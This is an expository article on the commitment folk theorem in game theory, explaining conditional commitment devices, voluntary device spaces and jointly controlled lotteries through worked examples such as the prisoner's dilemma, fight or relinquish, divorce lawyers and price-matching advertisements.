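# The commitment folk theorem: conditional commitment devices and how they compare with program games

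## Why would players condition their commitments on each other?

The commitment folk theorem is a result in game theory about players who meet once, choose at the same moment, and may bind themselves beforehand to a way of choosing. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved in *A commitment folk theorem* that two such players, given a rich enough set of possible commitments, can reach in equilibrium any payoffs that the game allows and that give each player at least what they could secure alone. These include the payoffs from mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Research on program games, in which players submit computer programs that read each other's source code, has produced similar results.

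Conditional commitments are common outside mathematics. A shop that advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any competitor has committed to a pricing rule. A buyer who signs a contract owes the money only if the seller signs too. Such commitments are hard to state in general without contradiction, and two small games show why.

### Two base games

A game in normal form consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose once and simultaneously. Their commitments determine which actions they take in a game of this kind, called the base game. The first base game is the prisoner's dilemma. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

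| | cooperate (C) | defect (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate (C)** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **defect (D)** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gains one unit by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get 1, although both would prefer to cooperate and get 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing their own strategy alone.

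The second base game comes from Kalai and colleagues, who call it "fight or relinquish".

| | fight | relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting again gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual fighting is the only equilibrium. But here no cell gives both players more than 2. They can do better on average only if one gives way while the other gets 10, and for this to be fair, chance has to decide who gives way.

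Players can randomize independently, each using a mixed strategy (a probability distribution over their own actions), or jointly, using a correlated strategy (a probability distribution over pairs of actions). Suppose both players watch a coin and play (fight, relinquish) on heads and (relinquish, fight) on tails. Each then expects 5. Independent mixing cannot match this, because the players will sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If each fights with probability *p*, each expects 2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 8*p*². The best they can do is *p* = 5/8, which gives each of them 3.125.

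The feasible payoffs of a game are the expected payoffs that correlated strategies can yield, which are all the weighted averages of the payoff pairs in its table.

### What a folk theorem claims

A player would not accept every feasible payoff. A player's minmax value is the lowest expected payoff the other player can hold them to when they respond optimally to the other's mixed strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose player 2 cooperates with probability *q*. Player 1's best reply is to defect, which gives an expected payoff of 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*. Player 2 minimizes this by never cooperating, so the minmax value is 1. In fight or relinquish, if player 2 fights with probability *q*, player 1's best reply is to fight, which gives an expected payoff of 2*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 8*q*. Player 2 minimizes this by always fighting, so the minmax value is 2. Both games are symmetric,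 so player 2 has the same minmax values.

Payoffs are individually rational if they give every player at least their minmax value. An equilibrium of the base game cannot give any player less, since that player could get at least that much by switching to a best reply.

In fight or relinquish, with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical, the feasible payoffs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). Mutual fighting gives (2, 2), which lies inside the triangle. Removing every point that gives either player less than 2 leaves the region, a smaller triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2). Along its sloping side the two payoffs add up to 10, so neither player can gain there except at the other's expense. The coin toss gives (5, 5), the midpoint of that side, and the corner (2, 8) is a lottery in which player 1 gets the 10 one time in five.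 In the prisoner's dilemma, the same procedure leaves a four-sided region with corners (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1).

A folk theorem is a result that equilibria can reach every payoff in such a region. The classic version is about repeated games. If the players play the same base game round after round, with no known last round, and care enough about later rounds, then essentially every feasible and individually rational payoff is the average payoff of some equilibrium. In fight or relinquish, for example, the players can take turns, so that player 1 gets 10 in odd rounds and 0 in even ones, player 2 gets the reverse, and both average 5. Each player keeps to this because the other uses a trigger strategy. A player who fights when it is their turn to relinquish gets 2 in that round instead of 0, but the other player then fights in every later round, so the player who cheated gets 2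 a round instead of averaging 5.

Players who meet only once can use neither the turn-taking nor the trigger. Kalai and colleagues call their result a folk theorem partly because it recovers the same set of payoffs without repetition.

### One player makes a promise

In a repeated game, players can respond in later rounds to what others did in earlier ones. In a single-round game, they need another way to respond to each other, and the obvious candidate is a binding promise.

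An unconditional promise to cooperate does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, even if it is binding. Suppose player 1 makes one and player 2 knows it. Player 2 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so player 2 defects, and player 1 gets 0 instead of the 1 they would have had without promising. Letting both players promise does not help either, because a player who has not promised will defect. Both players get 3 if both promise and 1 if neither does, and if only one promises, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. Choosing whether to promise is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the original game.

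If player 2 has committed to cooperate exactly when player 1 does, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) use this case in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda on cooperation among people and machines, to show that a conditional commitment can succeed where an unconditional one fails. They also think conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, probably because the player has to bind themselves to a more complex pattern of behaviour.

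The example depends on unstated assumptions about timing, though. Player 1 must learn of the commitment before acting, and player 2 must be able to act on what player 1 did. Moving second is not enough. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one whose corn ripens second expects no return for helping first, so both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) turns this into a game in which player 1 picks an action and player 2 picks one of four rules for replying to it: always cooperate, always defect, match, or mismatch. If player 1 cooperates, player 2 earns 3 by matching and 4 by always defecting, so player 2 has no reason to match. Mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome. Being able to reply helps player 2 only if player 1's choice can depend on which rule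 player 2 has adopted.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) examines how people bind themselves to acts they will not want to perform. It deals mostly with threats. A driver threatens to bump any car that does not yield, or a union threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Neither wants to carry out the threat, either when making it or afterward, but each has a reason to be bound by it, because "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". The threatener might stake a reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent whose salary depends on going through with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise to cooperate with a cooperator needs this kind of support, because defecting would give the player one unit more. The threat to defect against a defector does not need it, since the player would defect anyway to get 1 rather than 0.

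According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), Schelling's work did much to make commitment a subject for game theorists. In the 1950s, most game theorists studied what coalitions could achieve together, and Reinhard Selten remarked in 1964 that this approach assumed the problem of commitment away.

In Schelling's examples, one party usually commits first and leaves the other with the last chance to avoid a bad outcome, as when one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop and the other, seeing this, has to yield. In the essay, he treats simultaneous commitment as a hazard because both parties may end up carrying out their threats, and he thought this prospect would itself discourage people from committing. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, observe that he never quite settles whether the parties to a conditional commitment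 move in sequence or at once. This distinction is crucial for a one-shot game with simultaneous choices.

### Both players condition at once

Kalai and colleagues show how two commitments that are each clear on their own can together fail to determine any outcome. In their example, two shops each advertise that they sell a product for $500 but will undercut any competitor's price by $50. If their prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first advertisement requires *p*₁ = *p*₂ − 50 and the second requires *p*₂ = *p*₁ − 50. Substituting one into the other gives *p*₁ = *p*₁ − 100, which no price satisfies.

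If both players in the prisoner's dilemma, not just player 2, can choose among the four rules, some pairs of rules have no consistent outcome and others have two. An outcome is consistent with a pair of rules if each player's action is the one their rule prescribes against the other's action. The table lists the consistent outcomes, with player 1's rule on the left and player 1's action first.

| | always C | always D | match | mismatch |
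|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always C** | (C, C) | (C, D) | (C, C) | (C, D) |
| **always D** | (D, C) | (D, D) | (D, D) | (D, C) |
| **match** | (C, C) | (D, D) | (C, C) or (D, D) | none |
| **mismatch** | (D, C) | (C, D) | none | (C, D) or (D, C) |

Twelve of the sixteen pairs of rules determine what both players do. The other four are the pairs in which both players condition. If both players match, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their rules don't determine which. If one matches and the other mismatches, one of them breaks their rule whatever they do. Without a definite outcome, these four pairs have no payoffs to compare, so the equilibria of the game are undefined.

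One solution is to stipulate the missing payoffs. Bastianello and Ismail count two matchers as agreeing on mutual cooperation, since both prefer it, and give every player the worst payoff in the game when the rules yield no agreement. They then prove their own folk theorem for two players, in which a pair of actions is an equilibrium outcome exactly when it gives each player at least what that player can guarantee with some fixed action. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. But the penalty for disagreement isn't part of the players' rules, and it can sustain far too many outcomes. Bastianello and Ismail note that with four or more players, every combination of actions becomes an equilibrium outcome, however badly some players fare, because no player can create a new agreement by deviating alone. The two-player theorem also covers only single pairs of actions,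 so in fight or relinquish it yields only mutual fighting.

Nigel Howard had avoided the undefined cells in his theory of metagames, published in 1971. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the theory starts with the prisoner's dilemma and builds a hierarchy of games by extending one player's options at a time. At the second level, player 2 chooses among the four rules while player 1 still chooses between two actions. Every pair of choices has a definite outcome, but this is the farmers' game again, and both players defect in equilibrium. At the third level, player 1 also chooses a rule, which assigns C or D to each of player 2's four rules, so player 1 has 2⁴ = 16 rules to choose from. This isn't circular, because player 2's rule determines player 1's action, which then determines player 2's action.

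At this level cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 commits to matching player 1's action, and player 1 commits to cooperating if player 2's rule is to match and defecting against the other three rules. Both then cooperate and get 3. If player 2 switches to always defecting, player 1 defects too and player 2 gets 1. If player 2 switches to always cooperating or to mismatching, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, so player 2 gets 0. Player 1 gets 3 by cooperating with a matcher and would get 1 by defecting, so neither player gains by deviating.

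It is less clear how a player should act on this hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how the players should decide which level they are on, and which of them should match while the other rewards the matching. It also asks why either should expect the other to carry out an intention the other would do better to ignore. This is Schelling's problem, and the hierarchy does not solve it. The number of rules also grows quickly, and one level further up, player 2 has to choose among 2¹⁶ = 65,536 of them. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this sort of complexity is why Howard's model found few applications.

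They describe the hierarchy a little differently, with each player at level *t* + 1 responding to the opponent's level-*t* rules. Taken literally, this puts both players on the same level, which would bring the circularity back, since each would have a rule for responding to something the other had not chosen. The calculation above works in the version that extends one player's options at a time.

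At the third level, player 1 reacts to player 2's commitment rather than to player 2's eventual action. Kalai and colleagues keep this useful feature, extend it to both players and drop the levels. In their model, each shop's advertisement must specify a price for every advertisement the other shop might place.

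## What is a conditional commitment device?

In the model of Kalai and colleagues, a device is something a player submits in place of an action, such as an advertisement, a lawyer or a signed contract. It selects the player's action based on the other player's device. Both players submit their devices simultaneously, the devices select a pair of actions, and the players receive the base game's payoffs for that pair.

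Formally, a device space consists of a non-empty set of devices for each player, D₁ and D₂, and a joint response function R, which assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices. If player 1 submits d₁ and player 2 submits d₂, they play R(d₁, d₂). Each device also has its own response function, which gives the action it selects against each device the other player might submit.

A device space turns the base game into a new game, the device game, in which the players' strategies are devices and the payoffs from (d₁, d₂) are the base-game payoffs from R(d₁, d₂). The players choose their devices simultaneously, so the definition of Nash equilibrium carries over unchanged. Each player takes the other's device as given when considering a switch, but the switch may change the action that the other device selects, whereas in the base game the other player's action is held fixed.

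The devices themselves never randomize. A player who wants to leave something to chance draws a device at random before submitting it.

### Why every pair of devices has an outcome

Unlike the matching and mismatching rules, a device responds to the other player's device, not to their action. Once both players have submitted their devices, those two devices determine both players' actions. Each player's action can therefore depend on what the other chose without either player moving second, which removes the timing problem that led Howard to build his hierarchy.

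Since R is a function, it gives each pair of devices exactly one outcome. Any assignment of action pairs to device pairs counts as a joint response function, so R doesn't have to pass any further test of consistency. Bastianello and Ismail credit devices with overcoming the circularities and the multiple outcomes.

Howard's hierarchy grew so fast because each level contained every possible rule for responding to the level below. No device space can contain every possible response to the other player's devices. A player with two actions can respond to *n* opposing devices in 2ⁿ ways, which is always more than *n*. If both players had a device for every possible response, each would have more devices than the other, which is impossible. The same argument applies to infinite sets. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring every response. Their device space is a list of the available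 devices, which can be short.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, compares conditional commitment devices with John Harsanyi's treatment of players who are unsure what the others know. Such a player has beliefs about the other players' beliefs, beliefs about their beliefs about beliefs, and so on. In 1967 Harsanyi avoided writing out this whole hierarchy by giving each player a "type" drawn from a fixed set. Commitment devices similarly avoid the need to write out a hierarchy of responses to responses.

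*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) defines a conditional commitment as a function from the other players' commitments to an action, and calls the space of such commitments "recursive and potentially infinite". This description recalls the hierarchy, but a device space doesn't have to be infinite. The paper's stronger objection is that players must reveal their commitments to each other, which may be impractical. In the paper's model, players first propose actions, then see one another's proposals and decide whether to commit. The proposals bind only if everyone commits. No commitment has to take another as input, but the players need two rounds of announcements before they act.

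The model of Kalai and colleagues requires devices to recognize each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, extend devices to any number of players, with each device responding to the whole list of devices the others submit. They point out that the folk theorems avoid circularity by having devices condition on the particular identities of the other devices. As a result, a device may fail to cooperate with an unfamiliar one that would have made exactly the same decisions.

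### Hiring a lawyer

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the model with a divorce. The spouses are in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means being conciliatory and defecting means being aggressive. Each may appear in person or hire a lawyer, who is either tough or flexible. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other spouse has also hired a flexible lawyer and defects otherwise. The lawyers know each other's types.

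A spouse who appears in person either cooperates or defects. The model represents these two options as neutral devices, each of which plays a fixed action that no opposing device can react to. Each player therefore has four devices, and the table gives the actions and payoffs for all sixteen pairs. Player 1 picks the row, and player 1's action and payoff come first.

| | flexible | tough | neutral C | neutral D |
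|---|---|---|---|---|
| **flexible** | (C, C): 3, 3 | (D, D): 1, 1 | (D, C): 4, 0 | (D, D): 1, 1 |
| **tough** | (D, D): 1, 1 | (D, D): 1, 1 | (D, C): 4, 0 | (D, D): 1, 1 |
| **neutral C** | (C, D): 0, 4 | (C, D): 0, 4 | (C, C): 3, 3 | (C, D): 0, 4 |
| **neutral D** | (D, D): 1, 1 | (D, D): 1, 1 | (D, C): 4, 0 | (D, D): 1, 1 |

Suppose both players hire flexible lawyers, so both cooperate and get 3. If player 1 switches to a tough lawyer or to neutral D, player 2's flexible lawyer defects too, and player 1 gets 1. If player 1 switches to neutral C, player 2's lawyer still defects, and player 1 gets 0. The same holds for player 2, so the pair is an equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues liken this to tit-for-tat, the repeated-game strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Here, the other player's lawyer reacts to the switch within a single round.

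A strategy is weakly dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative whatever the other player does, and for each alternative there is some case in which it does better. The flexible lawyer meets this test. Player 1's payoffs, read down the columns, are as follows.

| Player 1's device | against flexible | against tough | against neutral C | against neutral D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **flexible** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
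| **tough** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **neutral C** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **neutral D** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Hiring the flexible lawyer gives a higher payoff than neutral C in every column. It gives a higher payoff than the tough lawyer and neutral D only in the column where the other player has also hired a flexible lawyer, and the same payoff in the other three. The 2007 working paper called the cooperative pair a dominant-strategy equilibrium, while the published article says more exactly that the flexible lawyer is weakly dominant.

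Because of these ties, there are other equilibria. If player 2 has hired a tough lawyer or chosen neutral D, player 1 gets 1 from any device except neutral C and has no reason to switch to a flexible lawyer. All four pairs in which each player uses either a tough lawyer or neutral D are therefore equilibria with mutual defection. These equilibria are fragile, though, because hiring a flexible lawyer is player 1's unique best choice if player 1 thinks there is any chance that player 2 will hire one too. If that probability is *q*, hiring a flexible lawyer is worth 2*q* more to player 1 than defecting unconditionally.

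This calculation assumes that lawyers are free, as the working paper states explicitly. If a lawyer costs *f*, two players with flexible lawyers each get 3 − *f*, and a player who dismisses theirs and defects in person gets 1. Cooperation therefore remains an equilibrium for any fee up to 2. But with any positive fee, the flexible lawyer is no longer weakly dominant, because against an opponent who defects in person it yields 1 − *f*, while neutral D yields 1.

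The table also shows how devices can correlate the players' actions. Suppose each player independently tosses a coin to choose between a flexible and a tough lawyer. Both cooperate if both coins select the flexible lawyer, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise both defect. The players never end up with one cooperating and the other defecting, which would happen half the time if they tossed coins to choose their actions directly. Tossing coins to choose lawyers isn't an equilibrium, since each player would rather hire the flexible lawyer for certain, but it produces a correlated strategy that the players couldn't produce by choosing actions independently.

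### Advertisements that read each other

Kalai and colleagues would have the newspaper, or some legal authority, refuse advertisements like the two $50 undercutting promises, which don't determine a price when paired with each other.

One simple format guarantees that every advertisement passes this check. An advertisement consists of a posted price *p* and a response rule *h*, and the rule reads only the other shop's posted price. If shop 1 advertises (*p*₁, *h*₁) and shop 2 advertises (*p*₂, *h*₂), the selling prices are

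R(d₁, d₂) = (*h*₁(*p*₂), *h*₂(*p*₁)).

Suppose both shops post $500 with the rule "charge $50 less than the other shop's posted price". Both then sell at $450. If shop 2 posts $480 instead, shop 1 sells at $430 and shop 2 still sells at $450. Neither shop's selling price depends on the other's, so the rules are not circular. However, this promise differs slightly from the original one. When both shops post $500, each undercuts the other's posted price but not its selling price.

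This difference affects which prices the shops can sustain. In the base game, production costs nothing, and buyers go to the cheaper shop or split equally if the prices are the same. Suppose both shops post $500 and promise to match any lower posted price. If shop 1 lowers its posted price to $450, shop 2 matches it, and shop 1 gains no customers. But if shop 1 keeps its posted price at $500 and changes its rule to "beat the other shop's posted price by $10", it sells at $490. Shop 2's rule responds only to shop 1's posted price, which is still $500, so shop 2 sells at $500 and loses every customer.

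No choice of *h*₂ prevents this, because shop 2's selling price depends only on what shop 1 posts. If shops may use any rule, each can change its own selling price without affecting the other's. So any equilibrium pair of advertisements produces selling prices that were already an equilibrium without advertisements. The format makes the outcome well defined but doesn't help the shops keep prices up.

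Economists who study price guarantees have found the same divide. Edlin and Emch (1997), in *The Welfare Losses From Price Matching Policies*, summarize several models in which promises to match prices keep them high. They note that Corts and, separately, Hviid and Shaffer found that prices become competitive again if firms can beat posted prices as well as match them, because a firm can then charge a final price that no rival's guarantee covers. In models by Doyle and by Edlin, guarantees can also cover final prices, and monopoly prices return.

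Most real guarantees seem to be of the limited kind. In *On the Incidence and Variety of Low-Price Guarantees*, Arbatskaya, Hviid and Shaffer (2004) collected 515 guarantees from newspapers in 37 US metropolitan areas. They conclude that most do not fit the theory that firms use guarantees to keep prices high, partly because the guarantees tend to apply only to rivals' advertised prices.

The general definition of a device is broader than this format and lets a shop's price depend on the other shop's whole advertisement, including its rule. Suppose both shops announce: "We charge $500 if our competitor's advertisement is word for word the same as this one, and otherwise we give the product away." Both sell at $500 and divide the customers. If one shop changes its advertisement in any way, the other gives the product away and the first earns nothing, so neither wants to change. The rule doesn't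 depend on the competitor's selling price, so the outcome is still well defined. The same base game can therefore have quite different equilibria depending on the device space, so it matters who decides which devices exist.

### The option not to commit

A device space could force players into commitments they would rather avoid. If each spouse in the divorce had to hire a flexible lawyer, cooperation would follow trivially. Kalai and colleagues therefore focus on voluntary device spaces, in which each player can still play the base game as it stands. This requires a neutral device for every action, and neutral devices must satisfy two conditions.

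- Unconditioned play: a neutral device plays its action whatever device it meets.
- Private play: every opposing device responds in the same way to all of a player's neutral devices, so it cannot react to which action a neutral device holds.

Both conditions hold in the lawyer table. Unconditioned play holds because player 1's action is C in every cell of the neutral C row and D in every cell of the neutral D row. Private play holds because player 2's actions are D, D, C and D in both rows, so none of player 2's devices distinguishes a player 1 who will cooperate in person from one who will defect in person. The columns for player 2's neutral devices also meet both conditions. The four cells where the neutral rows and neutral columns meet reproduce the original prisoner's dilemma.

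The private-play condition explains why the flexible lawyer defects against a spouse who has come to cooperate in person. The lawyer can't tell that spouse from one who has come to defect, so the lawyer has to treat them alike. If the lawyer cooperated with both, a player could choose neutral D against a flexible lawyer and get 4 instead of 3, and the cooperative equilibrium would disappear. A device that matched the other player's action, cooperating with neutral C and defecting against neutral D, would violate private play. So would any device that could detect from a computer program's code that the program always cooperates, which is one reason the condition matters for comparing devices with programs.

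Private play conceals an uncommitted player's action, but not the fact that the player is uncommitted. A device can therefore treat all neutral devices worse than it treats other devices. The flexible lawyer does this by cooperating with another flexible lawyer and defecting against anyone who appears in person. In this example, neutral D and the tough lawyer both always defect and have identical rows in the table, so they differ only in whether the player is committed. Another device space could include a lawyer who cooperates with tough lawyers and defects against everyone who appears in person, but no voluntary device space could include a lawyer who singles out neutral D.

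In the advertisement format, a shop might try to opt out by posting $500 with a rule that always returns $500. This satisfies unconditioned play, since the shop sells at $500 whatever its competitor advertises, but it fails private play, because the competitor's selling price may depend on whether the shop posted $500 or, say, $480. To make the space voluntary, the newspaper would have to let a shop stay out of Friday's paper and set its price in the store. Every advertisement would then also have to include one fixed selling price that applies when the competitor has not advertised, whatever that competitor charges.

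## What does the theorem say, and why is it true?

The lawyers and the word-for-word advertisements each sustain one good outcome in one particular game. Kalai and colleagues prove that devices can do the same for every feasible, individually rational payoff of any two-player game. They call a device space complete for a base game if each of these payoffs is the payoff of some equilibrium of the device game, where the players may draw their devices at random. Their Theorem 1 states:

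For every two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a complete voluntary device space.

The theorem uses a single list of devices for all payoffs, whereas a weaker theorem would build a new device space for each one. In fight or relinquish, the same list supports (5, 5), (2, 8), (2, 2) and every other point in the triangle, and the payoffs depend only on which devices the players submit.

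### When one lawyer is enough

Target payoffs are easy to support when they come from a single action pair and each player can hold the other to the minmax value with one fixed action. Each player then needs only one committed device in addition to the neutral ones. This device plays the player's part of the target pair against the other player's committed device, and the punishing action against any neutral device. A player who switches to a neutral device gets at most the minmax value, which is no more than the target gives them. The flexible lawyer works this way, with cooperation as the target and defection as the punishment.

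An earlier theorem was limited to these easy cases. As Kalai and colleagues describe it, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed in 1991 that players who delegate to agents can reach the payoffs of any action pair that improves on an equilibrium in fixed actions. That covers cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help in fight or relinquish, where no action pair improves on mutual fighting for both players.

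To be complete, a device space must also work when the target payoffs require a lottery, and when no fixed action punishes harshly enough.

### Drawing lots without a referee

To get 5 each in fight or relinquish, the players need to toss a coin for who relinquishes, and the result must bind them both. One option is to assume a public coin, a trustworthy random signal that every device can read, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) do in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, the published version of their 2022 paper. They add that players without a trusted third party could all use the same natural source of randomness.

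Kalai and colleagues instead have the players produce the randomness themselves through a jointly controlled lottery, a random draw that combines both players' numbers so that neither player can change the odds alone. They illustrate this with a dispute over something indivisible, such as custody of a child. Each player either insists or yields. If exactly one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, neither is awarded custody and both get 0. If each player tossed their own coin to decide, both would get 0 half the time, and each would get only 1.25 on average.

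Suppose the players sign a contract under which each submits the integer 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the integers match, player 1 insists and player 2 yields. Otherwise, player 1 yields and player 2 insists. If one player picks 1 or 2 with equal probability, the chance of a match is one half whichever integer the other submits. So when both players pick this way, each has an expected payoff of 2.5, and neither can improve their odds by choosing differently.

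This depends on each player choosing the two integers equally often. If player 1 wrote 1 in 60% of cases and player 2 knew it, player 2 would always write 2. The integers would then differ 60% of the time, which would raise player 2's expected payoff to 2.6 and lower player 1's to 2.4. A single pair of envelopes doesn't protect against this, but *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) shows how to combine a series of draws from two biased coins so that the result comes as close as desired to any chosen distribution, even if an adversary controls one of the coins.

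The envelopes must also stay sealed until both players have submitted them, since a player who read the other's integer first could choose the outcome. Kalai and colleagues describe a cryptographic substitute for the envelopes. Each player openly submits a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract depends on whether both integers have the same number of prime factors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can in practice work out how many prime factors an integer has, but the player who constructed it can easily reveal them later.

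*Tyche* (2024), a paper on cryptographic lotteries, describes a two-party protocol in which each participant publishes a commitment to a random bit and later opens it. The winner depends on whether the bits match. A player who sees that they are about to lose might refuse to open their commitment, but they gain nothing by refusing, because if only one participant opens, that participant wins automatically.

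### A lottery inside the devices

A device space can implement the same lottery. In fight or relinquish, each player has two committed devices, labelled 1 and 2, and a neutral device for each action. If both players submit committed devices with the same label, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If the labels differ, player 1 relinquishes and player 2 fights. A committed device always fights against a neutral device. The table gives the payoffs, with player 1 choosing the row.

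| | committed 1 | committed 2 | neutral fight | neutral relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **committed 1** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **committed 2** | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **neutral fight** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **neutral relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose player 2 tosses a coin to choose between the two committed devices. Player 1 then expects 5 from either committed device, 2 from neutral fight and 0 from neutral relinquish. Player 2 faces the same choice if player 1 tosses a coin, so the two coin tosses are an equilibrium with payoffs (5, 5), and the players need no coin toss from outside the game.

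However, two labels give only even odds. To support (2, 8), the lottery has to give player 2 the 10 four times out of five. A complete device space must allow any odds.

### Hiding the punishment

In fight or relinquish, a player can punish the other simply by fighting. Kalai and colleagues construct a second game in which punishment is harder. It has two styles of fighting, A and B. Player 1, a trend setter, does better when the styles differ, while Player 2, a copier, does better when they match.

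| trend setter \ copier | style A | style B | relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the copier always uses the same style, the trend setter can use the other one and get 3. But if the copier uses each style half the time, the trend setter gets 1 or 3 with equal probability whichever style it picks, so its expected payoff is 2. The copier can't hold the trend setter below 2 with any strategy, so 2 is the trend setter's minmax value. The copier's minmax value is also 2, for the same reason.

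The feasible and individually rational payoffs form the same triangle as in fight or relinquish, with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2). But no single action pair in this game gives payoffs in the triangle, because every cell gives one player 1 or 0. The game also has no equilibrium in fixed actions, so the 1991 delegation theorem does not apply.

Devices can't randomize, so the copier has to choose one at random before submitting it. Suppose the target is (2, 8), and the copier's choice is between a device that punishes with style A and one that punishes with style B. The trend setter's device responds to whichever device the copier submits. If the trend setter has a device that chooses style B against the first and style A against the second, switching to it gives the trend setter 3 every time. That is more than the 2 the trend setter gets at the target, so (2, 8) is no longer an equilibrium.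 Switching helps only when the target gives the punished player less than 3, so it doesn't rule out (5, 5).

Kalai and colleagues mention that a player could use a device that punishes any opposing device that reacts to the planned punishment. Their proof takes the simpler approach of leaving the reacting devices out of the device space.

### The devices in the proof

Each device in the proof has three parts, written (*x*, *r*, *s*):

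- *x* is a proposed correlated strategy for both players, or the word "none".
- *r* is a number between 0 and 1.
- *s* is a fallback, which is one of the player's own actions in the base game.

If both devices contain the same proposal, the players carry it out, using the two numbers to draw lots. If the proposals differ, or if either player submitted "none", each player takes their fallback action.

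To turn a proposal into a lottery, we list all the action pairs of the base game in a fixed order that both players know. There are four pairs in fight or relinquish and nine in the game with two fighting styles. A proposal assigns them probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₘ that add up to 1. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into consecutive segments with these lengths, one for each action pair. A number *r* selects the pair whose segment it falls in, which is the first pair *j* for which *p*₁ + … + *p*ⱼ ≥ *r*. We write *f*(*x*, *r*) for this pair. If *r* is uniformly distributed, meaning that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each pair is selected with the probability the proposal assigns to it.

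The joint response function is then

R((*x*₁, *r*₁, *s*₁), (*x*₂, *r*₂, *s*₂)) = *f*(*x*₁, *r*₁ + *r*₂ − ⌊*r*₁ + *r*₂⌋) if *x*₁ = *x*₂ ≠ none,

R((*x*₁, *r*₁, *s*₁), (*x*₂, *r*₂, *s*₂)) = (*s*₁, *s*₂) otherwise.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round a number down to a whole number, so the first line uses the fractional part of *r*₁ + *r*₂. It adds the two numbers and subtracts 1 if the sum is 1 or more.

This gives a jointly controlled lottery with any odds. As long as one player draws their number uniformly, the result is uniform whatever the other submits. If player 1's number marks a point on a circle with a circumference of 1, adding player 2's number moves that point a fixed distance around the circle. A point that was equally likely to be anywhere before the move still is afterward. For example, if player 2 always submits 0.81, values of *r*₁ below 0.19 produce results between 0.81 and 1, and the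 other values produce results between 0 and 0.81. The two parts of player 1's range swap places but keep their lengths, so the result is still uniform.

The space is also voluntary. A player's neutral device for an action *s* is (none, 0, *s*). It always plays *s*, because a device that proposes nothing can never match another's proposal. The opposing device always plays its own fallback against it, whatever *s* is. Committed devices whose proposals differ also play their own fallbacks regardless of each other's, so the trend setter has no device whose action can depend on which style the copier has drawn.

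Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2007 working paper that the device space depends only on the actions in the base game, not the payoffs. Someone who knew the players' options but not their preferences could build it. The same devices would work for both the prisoner's dilemma and the fight or relinquish game once the two actions were renamed. The players do need to know the payoffs to work out which proposals are individually rational and which fallbacks punish effectively.

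### One play of fight or relinquish

To reach (5, 5), both players propose a lottery that selects (fight, relinquish) or (relinquish, fight) with probability ½ each. Each player also draws a number uniformly and chooses fighting as the fallback, since fighting holds the other player to a payoff of 2. The action pairs (fight, fight), (fight, relinquish), (relinquish, fight) and (relinquish, relinquish), in that order, have probabilities 0, ½, ½ and 0, so a result up to 0.5 from the two draws selects (fight, relinquish) and a higher one selects (relinquish, fight).

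Suppose player 1 draws 0.37 and player 2 draws 0.81. The sum is 1.18, and its fractional part is 0.18. This selects (fight, relinquish), so player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 0. The fallbacks do not affect the outcome.

Afterward, player 2 may wish they had submitted another number, since any number between 0.13 and 0.63 would have beaten player 1's 0.37. But player 2 had to submit a device without knowing player 1's number. With 0.81, player 2 wins if player 1's number is below 0.19 or above 0.69. These ranges have lengths 0.19 and 0.31, which add up to one half. Any other number player 2 could have submitted gives the same chance of winning.

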